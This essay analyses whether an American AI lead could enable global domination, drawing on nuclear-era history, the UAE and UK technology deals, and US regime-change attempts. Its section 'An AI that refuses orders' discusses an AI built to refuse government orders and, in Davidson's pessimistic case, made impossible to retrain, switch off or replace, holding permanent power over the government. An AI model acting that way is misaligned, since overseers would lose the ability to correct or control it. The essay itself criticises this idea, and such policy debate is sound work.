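The United States has previously held a technological lead that looked decisive. From July 1945 to August 1949 it was the only country with atomic bombs, and it neither conquered the Soviet Union nor threatened to attack it to stop it from building its own. Supporters of American leadership can reasonably cite this as restraint. The evidence is stronger if the United States could have won a war against the Soviet Union, which depends partly on the size of its arsenal. The American figures here come from the Defense Department, and the Soviet figures are historians' estimates.

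| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 120 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 200 |

For most of the monopoly, the arsenal was even weaker than one would guess from these numbers. Crews stored the bombs in parts, and a team of 39 needed about two days to assemble one. In 1948 the air force had only about thirty bombers that could carry them. In May 1949 a committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities, more than twice as many bombs as the United States had had a year earlier. The committee estimated that the attack would kill 2.7 million people and destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industry. But it didn't expect the attack alone to make the Soviet Union surrender or to keep the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe.

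Some people wanted to use the advantage anyway. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, argued in 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to build atomic weapons. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. In August 1950, a year after the first Soviet test, U.S. Navy Secretary Francis Matthews gave a speech proposing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The White House disowned the speech, and the air force suspended a general who had told a reporter he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week. President Truman said in a radio address that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

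The United States didn't dominate the world before 1949 in good part because it couldn't, but its weakness was partly a choice. It cut its armed forces from about 12 million people to about 1.5 million within two years of the end of the war and let production of atomic bombs slow down. Truman didn't learn how few bombs he had until April 1947. A government intent on dominating the world would surely have asked sooner and built more.

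The early 1950s are a better test of American restraint. By 1953 the United States had about ten times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, which had no reliable way of dropping its own on American cities. American leaders still rejected a preventive war, but such a war would have killed millions of people and risked losing Western Europe to the Soviet army. An AI lead might let a president get his way with few deaths, by switching off software or disabling an air-defence network. The Cold War therefore does not show whether American leaders would refuse to dominate a rival if doing so carried little risk and killed few people.

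The United States also offered to give up its nuclear monopoly. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would control dangerous atomic work everywhere, inspect for violations and punish them, with no country able to veto the punishment. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Under the American plan, it would have had to open its territory to inspectors and stop its own project while the Americans kept their weapons, and even after disarming, the Americans would still have known how to build more. The talks failed, and Soviet scientists kept working on a bomb.

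Britain, as an ally, had more reason to expect favours, because its scientists had helped to build the bomb. In 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Quebec that neither country would use it against anyone without the other's consent, and in 1944 they agreed to continue full cooperation after the war. They kept both agreements secret. In August 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which prohibited sharing atomic weapons information with any foreign country, including Britain. Most members of Congress had never heard of the agreements, and American officials couldn't find their copy of the 1944 one. Senator Brien McMahon, who sponsored the act, later told Churchill that he wouldn't have proposed it in that form if he had known about them.

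Congress broke a president's promise to Britain, a close ally, while doing its job, which included guarding an American secret. Nobody had seized power in Washington or was trying to dominate Britain. Some senators learned of the Quebec agreement in 1947 and were alarmed that it let Britain veto American use of the atomic bomb. In January 1948 Britain gave up that right in return for limited exchanges of information. The checks that supporters of American leadership rely on can protect allies, but they can also undo promises made to those allies, especially secret ones.

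Britain responded by building its own bomb. After a meeting with his American counterpart, the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, had told colleagues they needed one with a Union Jack on top. Ministers made the formal decision in January 1947, and Britain tested a bomb off Australia in October 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. After the Soviet satellite Sputnik frightened Americans that October, Congress amended the law, and the two countries signed an agreement in July 1958 that still governs their nuclear cooperation. The United States resumed full help once Britain had something to offer, but that took twelve years, and a country that Washington cut off from frontier AI might not have that long.

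### Promises that have to survive success

Roosevelt's promise failed under ordinary conditions. Patell and Guest examine whether the United States could make a promise that it would still keep after gaining a decisive strategic advantage. They want the promise to reassure rivals that might otherwise start a war to stop American AI. In their model, a restrained American government gains nothing from dominating others, while an aggressive one would gain V but has arranged in advance to incur a penalty m if it tries. The aggressive government holds back only if m is at least as large as V. When the penalty is that large, the rival is safe even if it can't tell which government it faces.

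Spending money in advance doesn't work nearly as well. If the government has already spent m on a gesture of goodwill, it gets V − m by dominating others and −m by leaving them alone, and V − m is always larger. An aggressive government would also gain more than a restrained one from avoiding an early war, so it would be willing to pay for the gesture and attack later.

Even a real penalty can come to matter less, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. If the United States would lose $1 trillion by attacking another country, that loss would be about 3% of today's $30 trillion economy but only 0.2% of a $500 trillion one. A bad reputation would also do less harm, because a country that no longer needed trading partners or allies could ignore their anger. If American voters benefited from a president's broken promise to foreigners, they might not punish the president for it.

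The type shift problem is that leaders and their aims change. One president's sincere promise is little evidence of what the next will do, and the opportunity to dominate the world might change even a president who meant to keep the promise. If each presidential election had a 5% chance of bringing an aggressive government to office, the chance of at least one such government would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, over ten terms and just under 10% over two. The number of terms matters because, as Patell and Guest note, a promise may only have to last until other countries catch up.

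They are more optimistic when rivals are unsure what will happen. Suppose China thought there was a 50% chance that AI could give anyone a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would get it first, and a 50% chance that an American government would then use it against China. The chance of all three would be one in eight. If American promises reduced the last figure to 10%, it would fall to one in forty, which might be low enough to prevent a war.

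This reasoning applies more to China than to Portugal. The United States has a selfish reason to reassure a country that could attack its data centres or start a nuclear war, and Portugal can do neither. General constraints on the United States would protect Portugal too, but a private assurance to Beijing would not.

Patell and Guest's more conventional remedies would make an attack slower, more public or harder to authorise. Regular diplomacy would let each new American government repeat the promise, although such promises are easy to make. The United States could appoint military leaders with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, and publish rules on how officials may use AI. It could also end the waivers that let the defense secretary reveal some secret weapons programmes to only a handful of legislators.

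Congress could demand a say before any first strike, but the law would need careful wording. One proposed law defined a significant conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts, or is expected to last, more than a week. An AI-run attack could fall outside that definition because it might take only a few hours and involve no soldiers. The rules on covert action also have loopholes. Presidents must normally tell the intelligence committees beforehand, but in extraordinary circumstances they can tell only eight leaders of Congress, or explain the action later "in a timely fashion". Patell and Guest suggest replacing that phrase with a deadline.

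Their more speculative remedies try to create penalties that grow with American power, or to make an attack physically impossible. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked anyone, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. The chips would become more valuable as AI did, which partly answers the power shift problem. The host would have to act before American forces took the chips back, and the United States would need to keep enough of its computing there for the loss to hurt. Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought, suggests something similar for a late stage, when allies might demand kill switches on data centres in the United States itself.

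An "active shield" would be a weapon that could fire only after an enemy had attacked, but its owner might fool it into detecting an attack that hadn't happened. A missile that disabled itself on entering certain countries' airspace would be simpler, since it would only have to detect its own location. Under "automatic degradation", a first strike would trigger damage to important American assets, for example by cutting power to military data centres, so a false alarm could be disastrous. All these devices also fail if the United States can secretly build weapons without them. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such measures today, and they aren't sure that it should.

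### An AI that refuses orders

Davidson would build the restraint into the AI. If other countries can't stay economically and militarily strong, he wants them to insist that superintelligence refuse to help the United States attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. Patell and Guest consider a weaker version, in which American companies would write respect for sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how a developer wants its AI to behave. Both would partly address the type shift problem, because the AI would keep refusing after an election.

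In Davidson's optimistic case, the United States could still grow as rich as it liked and defend itself. It would lose only the ability to take control of other countries, which he doesn't think Americans particularly want. In return, other countries would cooperate economically and would have no reason to attack its data centres or threaten nuclear war. Their people might be poor compared with Americans, but they would be free and very rich by today's standards.

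Davidson's pessimistic case is that a real guarantee of American restraint would require an "insane degree of irrevocable hand-off to AI". An AI that refuses an order protects a country such as Portugal only if the American government can't later change the AI. The United States would therefore have to be unable to retrain it, switch it off, build a stronger one, pass a law against it or bomb the data centres it runs on. To be that secure, the AI would need permanent military and political power over the American government. Foreigners would also have to verify that it had this power. Inspecting its training wouldn't be enough, and Davidson compares the task to predicting who would win a civil war.

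This objection seems to rule out a complete guarantee, at least while nobody can be confident that AI will do what its makers intend. The ability to correct an AI is one of the main safeguards against a badly designed one, and nobody could correct the mistakes of an AI that protected Portugal from Washington in this way. Such an AI might also protect the wrong people, because a small group that had already captured the American government could install one that respected foreign borders and kept the group in power forever.

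Even a perfectly obedient guardian would need a definition of interference. It could easily recognise an invasion, but would have more trouble deciding whether to help Washington draft sanctions against Portugal or withhold a new model from Portuguese hospitals. If it permitted these measures, the United States could coerce Portugal without attacking it. Davidson suggests that superintelligence could also guarantee other countries equal access to frontier AI. The hospitals would then get the model, but Americans would give up one of the main commercial and diplomatic advantages of leading in AI, so the sacrifice would no longer be small.

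A revocable rule would offer less protection but might be achievable. Patell and Guest point out that a government with access to a model's files can easily remove its refusals, so the rule wouldn't stop a determined president. It could still cause delay and require engineers to do something they knew was suspicious, and one of them might warn a journalist or an ally. Patell and Guest suggest audits whenever officials use a model without its safeguards, and a public process for changing the specification. Washington may resist even these measures. In the Anthropic case, government lawyers argued that a supplier's influence over its models was a security risk, and they would probably object more strongly to a model that could refuse orders on behalf of foreigners.

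Davidson expects governments to hand over control gradually, with no clear point after which people couldn't take it back. He wants middle powers to ask to see the specifications of the AI systems the American government uses, and to press for military AI that obeys international law.

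## The view that elites would spread concentrated power across borders

A Portuguese government could demand to see the specifications of American military AI, buy from several suppliers or limit foreign ownership, but its leaders might prefer to make a deal. Leaders and owners in many countries could join a dominant American group to become richer or safer. The group's power would then become global without conquest, because the ministers and generals who might have organised resistance would already have joined.

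The process would start with an offer of something valuable, such as frontier models, chips, investment or protection from a neighbour. Some people in the receiving country would gain much more than others, such as the minister who signs the deal or the family that owns the data centre. Ministries and companies would then build their work around the technology, which would make leaving expensive, especially for the people who had gained most. Finally, a ruler with foreign money and foreign AI would need his own citizens less, so they would have less power over him.

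The East India Company did something similar without AI. From 1798 its governor-general, Lord Wellesley, offered Indian princes troops in return for payment and control of their foreign relations. In 1801 the ruler of Awadh, in northern India, disbanded most of his army and gave up about half his territory to pay for the Company's soldiers. Thomas Munro, a Company officer, complained in 1817 that these arrangements made bad rulers worse, because a prince kept on the throne by foreigners had no reason to fear his subjects' hatred.

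### Why powerful people might join

An interviewer for 80,000 Hours objected that rich and influential people would also lose power if it became more concentrated, and that they have the means to fight back. Rose Hadshar answered that people often fail to act on their own interests. She pointed out that human extinction would be bad for elites too, yet they are divided about the risk from AI, and many ignore it. She expects wars, unemployment and arguments about AI rights to distract them from the concentration of power. They may also find it hard to learn who has the best models or the most computing power. She thinks they would fight the concentration of power "tooth and nail" if they could see it clearly.

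Her other answer is that joining might make them much richer. If AI does most of the work, a large share of income goes to people who own capital. An investor in Lisbon with shares worth €1 billion would have about €1.6 billion after ten years at 5% a year, but about €29 billion at 40%. Hadshar worries that people would accept such gains even if their children ended up with no political rights.

High returns alone wouldn't secure anyone's cooperation, though. If every shareholder earned a 40% return, an investor who opposed the dominant group would earn it too. The group would need a way to withhold the gains from people who refused to cooperate, for instance by controlling who could buy chips.

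Each leader can also have good reason to join even when all of them would be better off if none did. Suppose ten governments each have independence worth 10 points. A government that accepts an American offer gains 4 points, but each acceptance strengthens the United States and reduces each of the ten governments' totals by 1 point. Accepting therefore leaves a government 3 points better off, whatever the others do. But if all ten accept, each ends up with 4 points instead of 10.

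A parliament could change a leader's decision by ensuring he would lose more than 3 points by accepting, for example by removing him from office. But if only one parliament did this, its country would finish with 1 point while the other nine had 5 each. Democratic accountability in a single country could therefore leave it worse off.

Deals among powerful people often collapse because nobody trusts the others to keep them. Hadshar suggests that AI systems might be able to enforce agreements permanently, though she isn't sure this is technically possible. Several rulers could then divide the world's resources, each secure in his share. Separate states would still exist, but their citizens might have no more say than the subjects of a single world ruler.

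### Countries that use AI without making it

Some people expect developing countries to be affected first. They use frontier AI without producing it, so they can't correct a model's behaviour or easily replace the model if its supplier leaves. The supplier also answers mainly to the laws and voters of its own country. A model that refused to help with a coup in Washington might still help with one elsewhere, and the surveillance limit that Anthropic defended against the Pentagon covered only Americans. A foreign government or company that wanted minerals or a military base could offer to help a local faction take power in exchange.

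Elites might not have to spend much to spread concentrated power across borders. Microsoft planned to invest $15.2 billion in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), according to Fortune (2025), roughly three times Liberia's annual GDP.

Older technology may already have been used this way. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that Huawei employees had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents. Huawei denied it, and the newspaper found no evidence that executives in China had known or approved. If the report is right, Huawei's staff strengthened local rulers, apparently without any plan from Beijing.

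Liberia's history shows that an American company may not be able to count on the US government for support. In 1926 Liberia leased the tyre maker Firestone up to a million acres for 99 years and accepted a $5 million loan that gave American advisers a large say in its finances. When Liberia stopped repaying the loan during the Depression, Harvey Firestone asked President Franklin Roosevelt to send a warship, and Roosevelt refused.

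Even if developing countries are affected first, rich ones won't necessarily be next. A method that works where one family controls the courts and the telephone company might fail in Germany. Developing countries can also turn to China, whose open-weight models are cheap. This gives them some protection from American control, but it protects their citizens much less, because a president can use a Chinese model to watch the opposition as easily as an American one. The argument is therefore a better reason to expect more local dictators than to expect a single American-led group.

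### Chips for Abu Dhabi

The UAE is much richer than Liberia, but it also needs American chips. In March 2025 it promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. That averages $140 billion a year, about a quarter of the UAE's annual output ($540 billion, according to Fortune), although the country also has large savings to draw on. In May, President Trump visited Abu Dhabi, and the two governments signed an AI agreement.

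According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), the UAE promised, in return for American technology, to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as its own, and to bring its national security rules closer to American ones. It also agreed to cut its AI ties with China, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

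The centrepiece was a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Five gigawatts is about as much power as five large nuclear reactors produce. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) says the Emirati company G42 would build the campus, but its computing power was reserved for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. MEED's *US and UAE agree 5GW artificial intelligence campus* mentions earlier reports that the UAE might import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year.

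The UAE waited about a year for the first batch of chips under the partnership. In May 2026 its ambassador confirmed that they had arrived. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* quotes him as saying, "We are not hedging." The embassy also says that G42 is testing a system that lets American officials see in real time who is using the chips.

In July 2026 the United States relaxed its export controls for the UAE. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lets Emirati government agencies and approved companies receive AI chips without a licence. The approved companies include two Emirati AI firms, which must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again to keep their status. The UAE may therefore get chips more easily while American law gains more control over the firms that use them. The Bureau of Industry and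 Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) presents the change partly as recognition of Emirati support in the 2026 war with Iran.

The war also showed that alignment can be dangerous. Iranian attacks in March damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and in April Iran's armed forces threatened the new campus. The Straits Times reports that officials now want to spread most of the project across the country and put some of it underground. G42 said work was going as planned. Nagraj reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* on 8 December 2026 that builders had completed two buildings for the first 200 megawatts, 4% of the planned total.

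Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the president's brother and national security adviser, also controls G42, so he stands to gain from the agreement in both public and private roles. The benefits to him and to the country may well coincide, since the UAE needs a new source of income as it moves away from oil. But Emiratis who thought the country had promised too much could not vote him out. The Federal National Council, the closest thing the UAE has to a parliament, can only advise, and the rulers appoint half its members.

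The UAE is a poor test of whether such agreements weaken accountability, because its rulers didn't answer to voters beforehand. Hadshar estimates that oil provides about 70% of government revenue in the Gulf states, compared with about 30% in Norway. Norway has stayed democratic, perhaps because its institutions were already strong when the oil money arrived, or because its government still needs taxpayers. The second explanation implies that Norway's democracy would be at risk if AI eventually provided nearly all government revenue.

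### The $500 million stake

Sheikh Tahnoun also backed an investment in the American president's family business. As Weiss (2026) explains in *How a ‘spy sheikh’ bought 49% of the Trump family’s flagship crypto*, two of the sheikh's lieutenants, who both held senior positions at G42, signed a contract four days before Trump took office in January 2025. It gave a company tied to the sheikh 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency firm, for $500 million. The broadcaster KION, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that $187 million went to Trump family entities and at least $31 million to entities belonging to the family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's envoy to the Middle East.

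*Professionalized Corruption* (2026), a staff report by the House Oversight Committee's Democratic minority, accused Trump of accepting "digital kickbacks" from foreign interests. In June 2026, Senate Democrats alleged that the UAE had received favourable decisions after investing heavily in the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, according to IANS's *US Senate Democrats allege UAE investments influenced Trump policy* (2026).

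World Liberty Financial confirmed the sale but told Weiss that any link to the chip decisions was "100% false". A White House spokesperson said Trump's children manage his assets in a trust and that there are no conflicts of interest. Trump told reporters he didn't know about the deal and that his sons were handling the business, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Denies Knowledge of $500 Million Abu Dhabi Crypto Stake* (2026).

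The timing of the payment doesn't prove that it influenced the decisions on chips, because the Biden administration had already named the UAE a Major Defense Partner and let Microsoft send advanced chips there. The denials don't settle the question either, because a president can benefit from a family business that he doesn't run. If the allegation is true, elites cooperated across borders, but a foreign royal family initiated it by buying influence in Washington.

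The American press made the stake public about a year after the contract was signed, and the export rules still became looser five months later. Export-control law allowed the Commerce Department to issue the July rule without inviting public comment, and it shields such rules from most court challenges. Congress may do more, since Raw Story's *'What in the world?' Trump sons face big trouble* (2026) reports that Democrats plan to investigate World Liberty Financial once they control both houses.

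### A British tax

In September 2025, during a state visit by Trump, Britain and the United States announced a Technology Prosperity Deal covering AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, describes joint research, shared work on AI standards and efforts to promote exports of AI models and data centres. Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and other companies pledged £31 billion of investment alongside the deal.

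The deal was an informal memorandum, not a treaty, so ministers didn't have to put it before Parliament for ratification. But Parliament had already passed two laws that Washington disliked. One was a 2% tax on large companies' British revenue from search engines, social media and online marketplaces. The other was the Online Safety Act, which regulates what internet companies allow on their services. Ministers could not promise on their own to drop either law, because Parliament would have to repeal it.

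In December 2025 the United States suspended the deal. Free Malaysia Today's *US pauses US$40bil technology deal with Britain* (2025) says American officials were frustrated by these two laws and by British restrictions on food imports. British ministers, who had recently kept the tax in the Budget, said they wouldn't negotiate away digital taxes or regulation. City AM's *US puts UK tech deal on ice after Budget digital tax move* quotes an official as saying, "We'll stand our ground."

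The tax raises about £800 million a year, so the promised investment was worth nearly 39 years of its revenue. The two sums aren't equivalent because the companies would own whatever they built. Still, a government that mainly wanted an impressive announcement would probably have given up the tax.

British leaders showed little hostility to American technology companies. Kirkwood reports accusations that Keir Starmer's government had put regulation at risk to look friendly to business and favoured large technology companies when consulting on policy. Starmer's government also nearly cut the tax in exchange for lower tariffs. Andy Burnham, who replaced him as prime minister, had suggested that he would enforce regulation more firmly. By August 2026, Washington was threatening 100% tariffs on countries that introduced digital taxes, and Burnham's government was willing to "discuss" the tax.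 It reportedly planned to keep the tax until there was a global replacement.

Talks on the technology deal restarted in February 2026 but had not resolved the disputes by October, and companies had abandoned some of their pledges. Campaigners urged Burnham not to trade away the tax, and Kirkwood writes that the public largely opposed the data centres. British courts had no obvious part in the dispute. Parliament contributed mainly by passing the laws beforehand, while the press and campaigners made it hard for ministers to drop those laws quietly. None of this prevented American pressure or guaranteed that Britain would keep resisting it.

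Britain also looked for other partners without breaking with Washington. In June 2026 its business secretary proposed a similar technology partnership with the European Union (Martuscelli, *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU*, 2026). Britain quarrelled with the United States over taxes that year, but it also tied its armed forces more closely to American ones. In September, British and American defence officials announced a new partnership on AI and autonomous systems (Business Quarter, *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure*, 2026).

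The two cases can't show how much difference democracy made, because the UAE offered far more money than Britain and had no dispute with Washington like Britain's over the digital tax. But because Britain is a democracy, its ministers had to defend any concession in public, and a change of prime minister could reopen the question.

### When elites fall out

Elites who have a lot in common can still become enemies. Communist leaders shared an ideology and a network of parties, but Tito's Yugoslavia broke with Stalin in 1948, and Soviet and Chinese soldiers fought on their border in 1969. Nationalists may find cooperation even harder, because each promises to put a different country first. When Trump threatened European countries with tariffs over Greenland in January 2026, Jordan Bardella, the leader of France's far-right National Rally, called on the European Union to suspend its trade deal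 with the United States.

Rulers who are close to Washington also compete with each other. Saudi Arabia and the UAE both want to be the centre of AI in the Gulf. In December 2025 Saudi aircraft bombed a shipment from the UAE in the Yemeni port of Mukalla.

A ruler who joins a stronger partner can also lose his own power. The East India Company annexed Awadh in 1856 and exiled its last king, even though his family had been its ally for decades. Wealthy investors run a similar risk when they keep their money in another country. In 2022 Western governments froze the yachts and bank accounts of Russian billionaires, some of whom had spent years building connections in London. An Emirati owner whose company became American would have to consider what a later US president might do with it.

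But the Indian princes are also the best reason to doubt that such risks would keep elites from joining. More than 500 princely states survived until 1947, and the ruler of Hyderabad, whose family had made its agreement with the Company in 1798, was reputedly the richest man in the world in the 1930s. For most of these families, giving up control of war and diplomacy was profitable for over a century. Their quarrels with one another didn't protect India, because the Company could deal with each prince separately. An American group likewise wouldn't need a Saudi prince to cooperate with an Emirati one, as long as each had more to gain from working with Washington than from resisting it.

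Elite rivalry offers much better protection when a ruler has another strong partner to turn to. China could be that partner for many countries, as the Soviet Union was during the Cold War. The conditions the United States attaches to its technology therefore matter, because a ruler who has cut his AI ties with China has less to bargain with when Washington asks for something else.

### Telling an alliance from a takeover

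Close alignment with the United States is weak evidence of a plan to concentrate power, because governments have accepted investment and weapons from stronger allies for centuries. Even when a deal involves a suspicious payment, an ordinary explanation can still be more likely. Suppose that one deal in twenty is part of an attempt to escape accountability, and that secret payments to negotiators' families accompany 40% of those deals but only 10% of the others. Finding such a payment would then raise the chance that a deal is part of such an attempt from 5% to about 17%.

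Cases where a leader's interests conflict with the country's would be more informative. A leader's support for a data centre that enriches both the leader and the country reveals very little about motive. But if the supplier starts overcharging hospitals and a leader who owns shares in it defends the contract, private interest becomes a much more likely explanation. Investigators would need to know who owns the companies involved and whether the country could get equally good technology elsewhere.

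The terms for leaving matter too. Leaving an ordinary alliance can be very damaging, but a new government can usually read the agreement and decide whether to end it. Secret clauses that penalised a country for electing the opposition would be hard to explain as normal commerce, and so would AI systems in the police or army that a new government couldn't inspect or replace.

Coordination would also leave traces in more than one country. Leaders might help each other stay in office, for example by sharing surveillance of opponents or backing foreign candidates. The same investors might buy stakes in several ruling families' businesses shortly before those governments made similar concessions. A single case could be ordinary corruption, but a repeated pattern would be much harder to explain that way.

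By these standards, the British dispute looks like an ordinary alliance under strain. The main disagreements are public, and Britain is still looking for European partners. The Emirati case is less clear, because one man had both official duties and business interests, and the stake in World Liberty Financial stayed secret for a year. But the UAE also had good national reasons to want chips and American protection. Congressional investigators could help by finding out whether the officials who approved the chips knew about the stake, and whether anyone overruled the export-control staff.

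## Can courts and elections withstand American political pressure?

If a foreign leader refuses an American offer, the United States can try to replace that leader. It has tried this often, and political scientists' counts of the attempts give a rough idea of how well other countries' institutions have withstood them.

### Counting the attempts

Lindsey O'Rourke's *Covert Regime Change* (2018) compiles a dataset of American attempts to replace foreign governments during the Cold War. *Rule by Secrecy* (2026), a review of the book, puts the total at 70 between 1947 and 1989, all but six of them covert. The covert attempts included assassination plots, sponsored coups and secret help for dissidents.

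Most of the covert attempts failed. They replaced the target government 39% of the time (about 25 of 64), compared with 66% for the overt ones (four of six), according to SoBrief's online summary of the book *Covert Regime Change*. If one of those four overt successes had failed, the overt rate would have been 50%. According to a 2019 review in War on the Rocks, most of the operations didn't stay secret and many backfired in unexpected ways.

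The targets' survival rate of six in ten is weak evidence of how well democracy protects a country. Many of the failed operations were against communist dictatorships, where secret police caught the agents. According to SoBrief, the easy successes were against weak states with little international influence, such as Guatemala and the Dominican Republic. The dataset also leaves out governments that gave Washington what it wanted before anyone planned an operation.

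Dov Levin, a political scientist at the University of Hong Kong, found in *When the Great Power Gets a Vote* that the United States or the Soviet Union (later Russia) intervened in about one in nine competitive elections for national leaders between 1946 and 2000. Across 938 elections, he counted 81 American interventions and 36 Soviet or Russian ones, sometimes in the same election. About two-thirds of the interventions were secret.

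Levin (2016) says a great power intervenes in an election when it deliberately acts to help or hurt one side and gives up or risks something significant by doing so, which excludes a polite compliment to a candidate. The methods he lists include leaking damaging information, true or false, and raising or cutting foreign aid before election day. On average, the favoured side gained about three percentage points of the vote, which moves the margin between two candidates by about six. Open interventions worked better than secret ones.

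These averages come from elections in which a great power chose to intervene. Levin argues that great powers usually intervene when a local party is willing to cooperate, and a party that expects voters to resent foreign help has good reason to refuse it. Three points may therefore be a fair estimate when the help is welcome but much too high when voters resent it. *Introducing PEIG 2.0* (Levin 2025) extended the data to 2014 and covers 25.5% more years and 37.4% more cases. Some of the new cases came from rechecking the earlier period, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that interventions became more common.

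Foreign governments probably can't count on American voters to object when the US interferes in foreign elections. HKU Bulletin's *When Foreign Governments Meddle in Elections* reports surveys in which citizens of intervening countries, including Americans, had no problem with their own government doing this. It also reports Levin's finding that such interventions can increase domestic terrorism in the target country.

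### Guatemala and Chile

Jacobo Árbenz won Guatemala's presidential election in 1950 with about 65% of the vote. His land reform then took unused land from United Fruit, an American company. In June 1954 the CIA sent in a force of about 480 men under an exiled colonel, Carlos Castillo Armas. The Guatemalan army was more than ten times as large and could have beaten them. But a CIA radio station reported a huge rebel advance, a few planes dropped bombs, and officers feared that American marines would come next. They refused to fight and told Árbenz to resign, which he did on 27 June.

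As in a domestic coup, the plotters won because soldiers expected them to win, and the voters who had elected Árbenz had no part in the decision.

Chile had much stronger institutions, and at first they worked. In 1970 the socialist Salvador Allende came first in the presidential election with just over 36%, so Congress had to choose between him and the runner-up. The CIA tried to stop Congress from choosing Allende and encouraged officers to stage a coup. General René Schneider, the army's commander, insisted that the army respect the constitution. Plotters shot him during an attempted kidnapping, and he died three days later. The shooting outraged the country, and Congress elected Allende by 153 votes to 35.

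Over the next three years the United States cut off most loans to Chile, and the CIA spent about $8 million on opposition parties, a large newspaper and other groups. Allende's coalition still won about 44% in the congressional elections of March 1973, enough to prevent the opposition from removing him by impeachment. In August the Chamber of Deputies voted 81 to 47 to accuse his government of breaking the constitution. The armed forces overthrew him on 11 September, and General Augusto Pinochet ruled for the next 17 years.

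The US Senate's Church Committee, which investigated these events, found no evidence that Americans took a direct part in the 1973 coup. Chile also had inflation of several hundred percent, and Allende was quarrelling with Congress and the courts. He might have fallen without the CIA's $8 million, and nobody can say how much difference it made. Chile's Congress protected him in 1970, when most of its members accepted his victory, but not in 1973, when most of them wanted him gone and the CIA was helping to pay for their campaigns.

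These cases challenge the theory that democracies don't fight each other. Bruce Russett, one of its main defenders, answered that the targets weren't fully established democracies. Guatemala's congress, for example, had dismissed Supreme Court judges in 1953 after they tried to stop the land reform. Russett also argued that none of these operations was a war, which researchers usually define as a conflict with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Defenders of the theory can also point to the operations' secrecy, since a president who expected voters to approve wouldn't have had to hide them.

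Sebastian Rosato replied in *The Flawed Logic of Democratic Peace Theory* (2003) that the theory attributes peace to trust and respect between democracies, and that helping to overthrow an elected president does not show respect. Alexander Downes and Mary Lauren Lilley made a similar argument about Chile in *Overt Peace, Covert War?* (2010). The statistical rule still holds under Russett's definition, but it did not protect Árbenz. A country that wants to stay independent also needs protection from low-casualty methods, which a dominance project might rely on.

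### Brazil puts a former president on trial

In 1964 an American naval force set out to support Brazilian officers who were overthrowing President João Goulart, but the coup succeeded before the force arrived. Brazil's next serious coup plot came in 2022, when President Jair Bolsonaro lost an election to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and tried to stay in office. The commanders of the army and air force refused to help him. By 2025 he was on trial before the Supreme Court.

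President Trump, an ally of Bolsonaro, used tariffs against Brazil. In July 2025, the White House's *Executive Order 14323* (2025) added a 40% duty to many Brazilian goods, on top of an existing 10%. In the order, Trump objected to Brazilian court rulings against American social media companies and accused Brazil of "politically persecuting" Bolsonaro. If Brazil retaliated with tariffs, Trump would raise the duty by the same amount. He might reduce it if Brazil aligned "sufficiently" with the United States on security, economic and foreign policy matters.

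Washington also sanctioned Alexandre de Moraes, the justice in charge of the case, under a law meant for human-rights abusers and corrupt officials, and revoked several other justices' visas. On 11 September, six weeks after the order, a panel of five justices still convicted Bolsonaro by four votes to one and sentenced him to 27 years.

Two of the four justices in the majority would have had to change sides for Bolsonaro to win, so frightening Moraes alone would not have changed the verdict. Brazilian justices can serve until they are 75, and Lula could not order them to drop the case in return for lower tariffs, as a president who controlled the courts could have done. The tariffs mostly hurt exporters, who had no part in deciding the case.

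Some of the pressure came from people working with the Bolsonaro family. *Inside the Trump-administration campaign to return Brazil’s Bolsonaro clan to power* (Stargardter, 2026) cites ten current and former American officials who say two political appointees at the State Department, Darren Beattie and Ricardo Pita, pushed for measures to weaken Lula and help the Bolsonaros. Jair Bolsonaro's son Eduardo lobbied for sanctions on Moraes and visited Beattie in Washington. Three of the officials say Beattie and Pita told American diplomats that restoring Bolsonaro was official policy. After Jair Bolsonaro's conviction, the two appointees switched their support to another son, Senator Flávio Bolsonaro, and told embassy staff to avoid other conservatives who might run against him.

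Stargardter couldn't establish how much of this the White House or the secretary of state had ordered. The State Department replied that its measures were meant to fight drug trafficking and protect free speech, and that Brazilians had the right to choose their own leaders. If the officials' account is right, two fairly junior appointees were able to use American sanctions against a country of more than 200 million people.

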